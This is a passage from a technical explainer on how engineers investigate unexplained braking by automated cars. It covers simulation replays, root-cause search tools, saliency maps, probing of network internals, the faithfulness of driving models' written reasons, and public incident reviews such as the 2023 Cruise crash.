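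A drawback of closed-loop replay is that small errors build up. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested end-to-end driving networks on street scenes rebuilt from real recordings. In open loop, three networks predicted the car's motion about as well from the rebuilt images as from the real ones. But when one of them, UniAD, drove in closed loop, its path drifted further from the recorded one as the simulation went on.

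### Rebuilding a street from a log

A closed-loop simulator has to draw views that no camera recorded. One way to do this is Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as millions of soft, coloured blobs. A computer adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until pictures drawn from them match the recorded frames. It can then draw the same blobs from a metre to the left, or from where the taxi would have been if it hadn't braked.

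Nvidia's NuRec system needs about 75 minutes to reconstruct each scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that produces the blobs directly in about 1.5 seconds, for scenes of up to 30 seconds. The same driving policies ranked in the same order in both versions of the scenes. Teslarati reports that Tesla's own method takes milliseconds, and that the company tests new driving models in a learned simulator. Tesla could therefore probably replay the Austin drive, if it kept the data.

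Splatting works best near the recorded path. Farther away, the simulator may have to draw things the cameras never captured, such as the far side of a parked police car. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the results include blur, ghost images, missing regions and floating shapes.

A *learned world model* fills such gaps with plausible detail. It is a network trained on driving video to generate the next frames from the car's movements and a layout of the scene. OmniDreams, one such model, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. Engineers control it with a starting image, a written description of conditions such as the weather, and a map with boxes for vehicles and people.

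Waymo (2026) has built a world model that also produces lidar data. Waymo says the model can be used to test whether a car that yielded could safely have driven "more confidently", which is close to the question in Austin. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulated scene. In principle, somebody could do this with Niedermeyer's clip, but the model would have to generate whatever his camera missed, and only Tesla could run its software on the result.

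Invented detail is a serious drawback for diagnosis. If a world model adds a pedestrian-shaped shadow beside the police car, the software may brake for that shadow even though it wasn't in the original event.

Some systems combine these approaches. *Cam2Sim* (2026) converts real recordings into scenes for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and renders the camera images with splatting. In a test on one urban scenario, a camera-based end-to-end network drove more like it had on the real street with these images than with CARLA's standard graphics. The conference talk *Building close-loop simulation with realtime generative modeling* presents a system designed to reproduce the rare failures of end-to-end software.

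### How close the copies are to reality

A rebuilt scene can be good enough for choosing between two versions of the software and still fail to reproduce a particular braking. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) ran one end-to-end planner on real images and on redrawn versions of them:

| Measure | Real images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (overlap between the planner's map of its surroundings and the true one) | 46.0 | 37.6 |
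| Driving score | 62.3 | 61.0 |

The planner's map of its surroundings got noticeably worse, but its driving score hardly changed. That is reassuring about its average performance over many scenes, but the average could stay almost the same even if the planner stopped braking in a few scenes and started braking in others.

Nvidia's evaluation of OmniDreams has a similar limitation. It ran four driving policies for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with NuRec. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by their rates of collisions and of leaving the road. The evaluation didn't measure needless braking, so either simulator might reproduce it poorly.

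In the same evaluation, the two simulators produced similarly realistic video near the recorded path, but NuRec got worse quickly as the car moved away from it. OmniDreams instead drifts over time. Nvidia measured this with FVD, which compares the statistics of generated and real video (lower is better). OmniDreams's score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. An investigator should therefore start the simulation shortly before the braking, with just enough time for the driving network to build up its memory.

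The simulated car may also plan at a different rate from the real one. In Nvidia's comparison, the policies made a new plan every 533 milliseconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels more than 8 metres. The emergency lights that Feldman and colleagues measured made detectors' scores rise and fall 1.3 times a second, so a policy would plan only once or twice in each cycle. If the real car plans more often, it might plan from a bad frame that the simulated car misses.

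A more direct way to measure realism is to run the same release of the software on a real road and in a copy of the same scene, then compare the two paths. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, proposes this as a standard for the industry. Her company, Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, calculates a score:

realism = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi's own figure for its simulator is 99.7%, and the five examples on its page are lane changes and merges. Urtasun says a false detection that causes hard braking on the road, but not in the simulator, would produce a very different path. An average can easily hide such a case. If 999 scenes score 99.8% and one scores 50% because the simulated truck didn't brake, the average is still 99.75%.

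Urtasun also explains why matching the overall rate of hard braking isn't enough. A simulated truck could brake as often as the real one but for different reasons, such as pedestrians that aren't there instead of scraps of tyre.

According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that tests in its GAIA-3 world model closely mirror real driving. This claim is harder to assess. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

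Investigators can check the rebuilt scene themselves without waiting for a general benchmark. They replay it unedited and count how often the software brakes. If the software braked in 124 of 200 replays of the original images and brakes in 119 of 200 replays of the rebuilt ones, the copy is probably good enough. If it brakes in only 40, the rebuilding has changed something that affects braking, and results from the edited versions would be hard to interpret.

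### Searching for the cause automatically

Choosing the edits by hand depends on guessing the right features. Researchers have built programs that do the search themselves, mostly for modular software.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, describe one that replays an accident in a simulator and then works in three steps:

1. It changes the surroundings, for instance by moving a vehicle or removing a building, until the accident no longer happens. It prefers small changes and tries things that are close to the car and in front of it first.
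2. It compares the messages between the software's modules in the two runs, to find the module whose messages differ first.
3. It puts the original surroundings back and changes that module's settings until the accident stops again.

The program accepts a changed setting only if the car drives almost as it originally did until just before the accident. Without this condition, the program could accept a setting that prevents the accident by keeping the car parked.

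The researchers tested ROCAS on 144 simulated cases of 12 types, seven involving Apollo and five involving LAV, a research system that combines several neural networks with ordinary code. ROCAS identified a triggering object for every type. For ten types, covering 137 cases, it also found a setting that prevented the accident. In the other two, the driving software lacked a needed feature, such as a way to avoid a car approaching from the side, so no setting could prevent the accident.

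Four of the types, covering 14 cases, were sudden or needless stops. In one, LAV stopped in a roundabout behind a red truck. One of its networks estimates the probability that the car should brake, mainly for red lights and hazards, and LAV brakes fully when that estimate is above 0.1. The estimate is normally close to zero, but near the truck it hovered around 0.2. When the researchers removed the truck, LAV drove on. With the truck in place, LAV also drove on when they raised the threshold to 0.5, but it still stopped when they changed its speed limit.

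An investigator would want the same kind of experiment for the Austin taxi, and the result is convincing about the truck's role. The researchers' explanation is that the network mistook the red truck for a red light. That's plausible, but removing the whole truck doesn't test it. They could have tested it by painting the truck blue, which ROCAS can do.

A setting that prevents one stop is also not necessarily a good setting. In another type of case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that didn't apply to its lane, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that threshold would ignore a red light that its network detected with 80% confidence. The researchers tested their new settings on 200 cases and found that the car completed more trips than before, but those cases were slight variations on the original ones. They say that ROCAS can help to tune settings,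 not to fix them, and that a person still has to work out why the accident happened.

The search also takes a lot of computing. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and without the second step, ROCAS found no useful change within 12 hours. Comparing the messages cut the number of settings to search by about 86% on average.

Later programs do not use replay. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, which uses language models to compare a recording of a failure with the software's design documents and code. In one example that resembles a needless stop, Apollo stayed behind a nearly stationary car because its prediction module wrongly predicted that the car would move into its path. The error was in a filter that the developers had written to make Apollo less cautious.

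Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 faults in Apollo, 63 of which they had planted. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real faults. It ranked the faulty class, a unit of code that groups related functions, among its top five candidates for seven of them, but first for only two. Seven out of nine is 78%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 45% to 94%.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) also uses only the recording, in this case for heavy vehicles. Such methods are useful when nobody can rebuild the scene, but they only identify possible causes. Engineers still need a replay or a code change to confirm that one of them caused the failure.

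These methods have not yet helped much with end-to-end software, in which a single network drives the whole car. ROCAS and HINT both rely on modules, and neither team tested its program on end-to-end software. Feng and colleagues say that on such software ROCAS could identify only the object that triggered the accident. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a related method that uses counterfactual tests to link failures to the outputs of individual modules, which an end-to-end network may not have.

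*CorrectAD* (2025) deals with end-to-end planners. It uses a language model to describe failures and groups the descriptions by similar cause. It doesn't change the scene to test those causes, though. It also counts a plan as a failure only if the car would hit something, so a car that stops for no reason would usually pass.

Finding the object that triggered the Austin taxi's braking would still help, because engineers would then know whether to study the police car, a person beside it or something nobody had noticed, such as a sign behind it.

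### Edits that leave traces

An edited image differs from the original in more than the feature engineers meant to change. If they paint over a police car's light bar, they may leave a smooth patch where the camera would have recorded grain, or they may leave the bar's red and blue reflections on nearby cars. If the software no longer brakes when shown the edited image, the reason could be the patch rather than the missing light bar.

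Adding objects can also introduce errors. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that when its developers simply inserted an unusual object into the first frame, the video often had visual faults and the object moved inconsistently. The frame showed an object that was missing from the scene's map, and Nvidia trained another version of the model to handle this mismatch.

Engineers can check for such traces by removing the lights and then putting them back with the same tool. The scene should look as it did before, so the software should again brake in about 124 of 200 replays. If it brakes in only 60, the editing itself affects the result. Engineers can also edit a patch of the same size on a parked van, which should not change how often the software brakes.

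Flashing lights are hard to simulate. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) reported that no neural rendering method for driving data could yet handle lens flare, the effect that Feldman and colleagues blamed for unstable detection near emergency lights. A rebuilt scene without flare would make that explanation look wrong even if it were right. *FlowSim* (Wu and Marcos-Ramiro, 2026) predicts the numbers that a driving network would compute from the next image, instead of drawing the image, and passes them to the network's later layers. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. This removes drawing errors, but it also skips the early layers, where flare would interfere with detection.

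The surest way to get a clean comparison is to film the scene again. Engineers could park a police car in the same place, drive past with its lights on and off, and run the old software on both sets of recordings. Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a method between filming and simulation, in which a computer alters a real truck's camera and lidar data as it drives on a test track. The truck's brakes, computer and delays are real, and only the added objects are artificial.

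### Features that act only together

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when two features work in combination. Suppose the software brakes only when it detects both flashing lights and a person standing nearby. The counts of brakings, again out of 200, might be:

| | Officer present | Officer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 124 | 20 |
| Lights off | 18 | 15 |

An engineer who switches off the lights first prevents 106 braking events and may stop there, believing the lights were the cause. A colleague who removes the officer first prevents 104 and concludes that the officer was the cause. Neither would learn that the software drives past flashing lights without braking when nobody is standing beside them.

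The opposite case, in which either the lights or the police markings alone are enough to make the software brake, is easier to miss. Removing one leaves the other, so the braking count barely changes and both features seem unrelated to the braking.

The remedy is to test combinations of features. Five features, each present or absent, give 32 versions of the scene, and replaying each version 200 times makes 6,400 replays. If each replay lasts 20 seconds and runs at normal speed, one machine needs about 36 hours. That's manageable for one braking event, but the number of versions doubles with every extra feature, so engineers usually have to test only the pairs that seem most likely to have caused the braking.

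### Software that has since changed

Developers update driving software often, and an investigation may start months after the event, so a replay on the current version may not show why the earlier version braked. If the current version also brakes, engineers can study the problem, though the cause may differ from the original one. If it doesn't brake, an update may have removed the cause, or may only have made braking less likely in this scene and more likely in others.

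The same software can behave differently on a different computer. A faster chip may process frames that the car's chip skipped, so engineers may need to run the replay on the same model of computer as the car's.

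## Examining the network's internals and its stated reasons

Replays can show that a driving network brakes when a police car's lights are flashing, but not how the lights cause it to brake. Engineers who have a copy of the network can map which parts of the image influenced the braking, or read and alter the numbers the network computes before it outputs a command. Some newer driving networks also write out a reason for each action. Any of these can produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

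### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* is an image showing which parts of an input most influenced a network's output, according to some method. Many methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a given pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel on the light bar by 1% raises the braking command by 0.02 m/s², and brightening a pixel in the sky doesn't change it, the map is bright at the light bar and dark in the sky.

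Engineers can also make a map by masking. They cover one patch of the image with grey, run the network again, record how much the braking command changes, and repeat this for every patch. Masking is slower, since an image divided into a 40-by-30 grid needs 1,200 runs. The network may also react to the grey square itself, because its training images probably didn't include grey squares in traffic.

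Gradients can miss an obvious cause. Suppose a network brakes at 12 × *f* m/s², up to a maximum of 5.4, where *f* is again the strength of the flashing lights, from 0 to 1. At *f* = 0.9 the braking is at its maximum, so slightly dimmer lights make no difference. The gradient is zero and the map doesn't highlight the lights, even though the car wouldn't brake at all if they were off.

A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Here the gradient is 12 until *f* reaches 0.45 and zero after that, so the method attributes 12 × 0.45 = 5.4 m/s² to the lights, which is all of the braking.

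*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) cites driving research that used such maps as early as 2017, when Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues published an explanation of how an end-to-end network steered a car. The maps are popular because they are simple to make, but they only mark places in an image. A bright patch over a police car doesn't show whether the network responded to the car's lights, its markings or its position beside the lane.

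### Maps that don't depend on the network

A saliency map can look sensible even if it has little to do with what the network learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made maps for trained image classifiers, then replaced each classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change a great deal.

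Maps made with plain gradients changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers instead of at the pixels. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. The integrated gradients map still had a visible bird outline after the researchers had randomised several layers, but its positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

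The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. A police car has sharp outlines and strong contrasts, so a method that behaves like an edge detector would probably highlight it whatever the network was doing.

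Later studies have qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the right answer. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct map is, which makes any method hard to validate.

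Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to check the maps from a new kind of image classifier. An investigator can run it on the vehicle's own network by randomising the weights and redrawing the map for the same frame. If the new map still highlights the police car, the original map is no evidence of why the vehicle braked.

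A method that passes can still mislead. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that some of what a driving network responds to, such as lighting or weather, has no particular place in the image. Part of the network may also respond to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image at all. In one network they studied, the design of the image-processing layers tended to brighten the centre of the map, which could hide the real signal.

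### Reading a signal inside the network

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the numbers inside a network. To build one for emergency lights, engineers might run the driving network on 2,000 clips, half of them with emergency lights flashing, and record the numbers at one layer. They use 1,500 clips to find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high when the lights are on and low when they are off. If the probe classifies 97% of the other 500 clips correctly, that layer contains information about emergency lights.

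Finding information in the network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it to brake. A probe could perfectly read a police car's distance from the hypothetical network described earlier, which lists that distance but brakes only for the car's lights.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a similar gap in a real driving network. In one scene, a feature that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, which suggests that the network had detected that a left turn was possible. But the network's output was to go straight, and the feature contributed negatively to that output.

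A probe may also compute the answer itself from numbers that merely describe the scene. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* by training other probes on the network's raw input. They credited the network only with the improvement over those probes.

### Suppressing the signal

To find out whether the network uses a signal, engineers can suppress it and see whether the car still brakes. Let **h** be the list of numbers at the layer and **w** the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. Engineers replace **h** with

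**h** − (**h** · **w**) **w**

which removes the part of **h** that the probe reads and leaves the rest alone. They can instead set that part to its average value in ordinary driving, which is less likely to put the network into a state that never occurs on the road.

With invented numbers, the results of 200 replays each might be:

| Change to the network | Brakings in 200 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 124 |
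| "Emergency lights" signal suppressed | 21 |
| Equally large change in a random direction | 122 |

The random change is a control that lets engineers tell whether they removed the cause of the braking or simply damaged the network. The comparison gives them good evidence that this signal contributed to the braking, which a probe alone can't provide.

A probe for flashing lights may partly detect police cars instead, because most clips with flashing lights also contain a police car. Engineers can reduce this problem by including clips of unlit police cars and of other vehicles with flashing lights.

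If the car still brakes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes earlier research that found that testing components one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination.

Engineers can also amplify a signal to test whether it can cause braking. If the car brakes on an empty road when they strengthen its "emergency lights" signal, that signal can cause braking, but it may not have done so in the event under investigation.

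### Experiments on driving networks

One possible explanation of the Austin braking is a false prediction that a police car would pull out. Jeon and colleagues ran a relevant experiment on three networks that plan from the positions of surrounding vehicles, not from camera images. They used one set of probes to read a network's prediction of where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and another set to read the network's planned path for its own vehicle.

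The researchers then altered each network's internal signal for the other vehicle. In most cases they moved that vehicle's predicted position into the network's planned path, and in the rest they corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 62% of cases overall (36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 for the three networks). A prediction inside a network can therefore change its plan even when the scene stays the same. However, the researchers read the plan with a probe and didn't let the altered networks drive, and the cases include changes of route as well as speed.

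Probes can detect only what engineers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained without labels, so engineers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined the internals of a small network that drives using one front camera, the car's recent motion and its route. They edited images to turn green traffic lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. They then amplified those features one by one and measured the change in braking.

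The braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edits and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other (0.172² ≈ 0.03). The researchers acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't clearly affect braking. They tested only in open loop.

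Another of their results suggests that investigators should also examine the route and the car's recent motion. When they combined the same images with different routes and recent motions, only about a third of the variation in the features involved the image. The rest came from the route and motion. If the braking starts with those inputs, neither a map of the image nor a probe for police cars will find the cause.

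Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to change how a network drives. The network scores possible paths for qualities such as progress and obeying traffic lights. They set three features to zero, including one that had lowered several of these scores. The network's overall result on a driving benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The car stayed on the drivable area more reliably, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. A repair like this could make a car safer by one measure but more hesitant.

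Adding the autoencoder had itself lowered the result from 0.524 to 0.496, because it doesn't reproduce the layer's numbers perfectly. Investigators who use an autoencoder are therefore examining a slightly different network from the one in the car, and should first check that this network still produces the unexplained braking.

The researchers also found a feature for a car close ahead that affected the score for obeying traffic lights. This is probably causal confusion, since cars often stop close together at traffic lights in the training data.

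Gagvani and colleagues cite a similar 2026 experiment in which Swann and colleagues steered the movements of a robot that handles objects by changing individual features. These methods can influence what a network does, but none of these teams used them to explain a particular braking event on a public road.

### Driving models that write reasons

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. Waymo's *EMMA* (2024) describes a model built on Google's Gemini that outputs everything as plain text, including the path. Nvidia's Alpamayo, presented in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), writes one sentence linking an action to its cause, such as slowing down because of speed bumps. Another part of the network then generates the path. AutoVLA, a research model, writes longer step-by-step reasoning, and ORION answers a series of questions about the scene.

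Developers hope such text will improve the driving as well as explain it. Waymo wanted to use Gemini's general knowledge and ability to reason in steps, and Nvidia hoped to improve driving in rare situations. Regulators and crash victims would also find a written reason in a log far easier to understand than millions of internal numbers.

The path may not depend on the text, though. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, reports that some produce the text and the path from the same image features without using the text to plan. According to the survey, this is because writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Training on written reasons may still improve such a model's driving, even if the reasons don't explain how it drives.

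### Whether changing the reason changes the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reason affects its planned path. They let each of four models write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan again from the edited text and the same images. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images.

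For the three models that they tested on 349 driving events from an Nvidia dataset, the path moved by these average distances, in metres:

| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of the text, but even rewriting the decision moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA responded more to the presence of text than to its content. ORION, tested on another dataset, responded no more to a rewritten decision than to a paraphrase.

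These averages could hide large effects in a few scenes. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. In the earlier braking example, after 2.5 seconds, a car braking at 5.4 m/s² from 35 mph is 17 metres behind one that continues at that speed. The 2.1-metre average could therefore come from small shifts in every scene, or from the model switching between driving on and braking hard in about one scene in eight. To find out whether the stated reason affected a particular braking event, investigators would need to run the test on that event.

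In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons. They tested only one scene, so the result doesn't conflict with a small average effect over hundreds of scenes.

Across 13 models, how well a model answered questions about cause and effect in traffic had a correlation of only −0.1 with how accurately it planned paths. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

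### Whether the reason names the real trigger

A model's written reason may not match what it does. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, and checked which side its planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%), about the rate expected by chance.

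The measure can slightly understate how well Alpamayo's descriptions match its paths, because a car that edges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. But the paths described in Alpamayo-1.5's output as going left and those described as going right typically ended within a centimetre of each other, so the wording barely predicted where the car would end up.

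The researchers then used an image editor to remove the object a model had given as its reason, and ran the model again. The new reasons didn't mention the missing object, which suggests that the text depends on the image. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path, so at least one of those reasons must be wrong.

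Models may also name the most conspicuous object as the cause. Chembu and colleagues asked models about objects that were affecting the car and about visible objects that weren't, such as a vehicle parked out of the way. The ten models built for driving were on average 6.8 percentage points less accurate about the irrelevant objects, because they tended to treat those objects as causes. Such a model might wrongly give a police car in a parking lot as its reason for braking.

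*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios with a reward for reasons that match its actions, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how a car could compare its stated reason with its path as it drives. Such a check could catch a model that writes "continue at current speed" and then brakes. It would be less useful if the model wrote "yielding to emergency vehicle" but braked for something else, because the stated reason would still match the action.

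### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose an attribution map for a braking event is brightest over the police car, and the model's written reason is "yielding to emergency vehicle". Suppose engineers then remove the police car from the images and the car still brakes in 119 of 200 replays, compared with 124 of 200 when the police car was present.

The investigator should first check whether the edit left traces and whether the recorded speed was already falling. Removing a vehicle can itself also disrupt a network's driving. Jeon and colleagues found that driving networks left the road more often when all other vehicles were gone, although an empty road should be easier. Removing a parked van from the same scene would be a useful comparison.

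If the edit passes these checks, the car would usually have braked there without the police car, so the written reason does not adequately explain the braking, however well it matches the map. The map may be highlighting strong outlines, or the network may have detected the police car but would have braked without it. The agreement between the map and the written reason adds little evidence, because a conspicuous object can appear in both.

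The investigator can't conclude that the police car played no part, because an officer standing beside it might also be enough to make the autonomous vehicle brake. Engineers would have to remove both to find out.

Investigators could also run the "emergency lights" probe on the edited images. If it still reads "on", and suppressing the signal stops the braking, the network is probably treating something else in the scene, such as a red sign, as emergency lights. If it reads "off", they should look at the network's predictions about other road users, its route and the car's recent motion.

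Until one of those tests succeeds, the investigator can report that the car would probably have braked without the police car, and that the cause is still unknown.

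## How operators investigate, correct and retest

Only the company that operates an automated car can run most of these tests, because it has the log, the software and the training data. Outsiders learn how it investigates from recall filings, safety documents and, after a serious enough crash, a published review. Most public cases involve crashes or cars that failed to stop, but a company would probably follow the same steps for unneeded braking.

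### How a company notices an event

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. There was no collision or citation. Waymo found the event through field monitoring (checking data from cars in service), according to the report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Companies also rely on people to report problems. Waymo (2020) described a Field Safety Program that collects concerns from employees, riders and other sources. On Tesla's launch day in Austin, a bystander's video brought the braking to public attention, though Tesla may have already noticed it.

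Fleet monitoring finds only the events it is set to flag. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW monitors customers' cars that use its automated system. The framework assigns a team to analyse, around the clock, every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which a car that can't safely continue brings itself to a stop. A taxi that brakes for a parked police car and then drives on hasn't made this manoeuvre, so its operator would need a separate trigger for hard braking.

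A person in the car can report what happened, but usually not why. Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* describes a Waymo minivan that was clipped by a pickup behind it after stopping suddenly in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2020. The backup driver told police that the van had given a code that meant something like "stop recommended". This suggests that the software triggered the stop, but it doesn't show what the software was responding to.

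### Recovering the log after the Cruise crash

The best public record of a company recovering and reading a log concerns a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later published two reviews in one filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause.

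The data reached Cruise's staff in pieces. They had a 14-second video within minutes, but it didn't show the dragging. The full data were still in the car, which the police had to release first, and Cruise began to copy them at 1:30 a.m., four hours after the crash. Because this was a collision, the system gave the video priority, and a 45-second recording from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody received a notification until 6:28 a.m., when the system had finished processing everything else. (An engineer had worked out by 3:45 a.m., from data held by Cruise's remote-assistance centre, that the car had moved.)

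Exponent's engineers combined the video with the software's outputs and the records from the wheels and brakes. They also inspected the car and questioned Cruise's engineers. Their timeline, counted from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, includes:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
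| −0.25 | It commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion and triggers traction control |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation makes the software begin a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian because its software classified the collision as a side impact. The software inferred where a collision had happened from the object's tracked position just before it. The lidar sensors it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after this kind of side impact. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept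 the software from recognising this.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so the car had behaved as designed. As in the Tempe crash, the engineers could find the mistake because each stage had left its own record.

The reviewers' conclusion about the first contact is more open to dispute. Exponent thought the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to figures in Exponent's own report and argues that it could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), so it needed to brake at

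8.2² ÷ (2 × 6.6) ≈ 5.1 m/s²

if the brakes acted at once, or about 8.1 m/s² if they took 0.3 seconds. Koopman seems to be right that a stop was physically possible, but the margin was small.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Cruise briefed regulators and city officials that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company planned to play the 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging to state and federal regulators.

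Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and kept giving journalists an incomplete account even after they had the full video. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of withholding information about the robotaxi's second movement.

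The firm found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. That finding is less solid than the timeline because it rests mostly on employees' recollections and messages.

The reviewers interviewed 88 current and former staff but no regulators, and a forensic check could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024) also noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and its report left out GM's internal discussions.

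Cruise also waited more than a week to interview its remote-assistance team, even though one worker had seen the pedestrian flung onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise employ trained investigators and have a safety chief or senior engineer approve each crash report.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with the new version, the vehicle would have stayed still after the impact. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had shut down by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

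### Public accounts of Phoenix and Austin

Companies need not tell the public anything like as much about an event that injures nobody. On 20 November 2026 an empty Waymo met police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, and the company gave a step-by-step account to a local television station. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, Waymo's version runs as follows:

1. The car was waiting to turn right when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a police SUV.
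2. The tape came off the bumper and fell in front of the car, which inched forward.
3. The officer stepped in front and signalled it to stop, and it did.
4. The officer contacted Waymo's support staff. The car then backed up and left by another route.

The station itself reported that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection, which suggests that it failed to detect the tape or to stop for it. Waymo's account, in which the car moved after the tape fell, suggests instead that the software wrongly treated the road as open again. That account doesn't explain why the software did so with a police SUV still there.

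Tesla has given no comparable account of the Austin braking. Waymo's account is more useful because it makes claims that could be checked against a log. However, outsiders do not have logs from either car, so they cannot check Waymo's account or anything Tesla may have concluded privately.

### Searching the fleet and restricting cars

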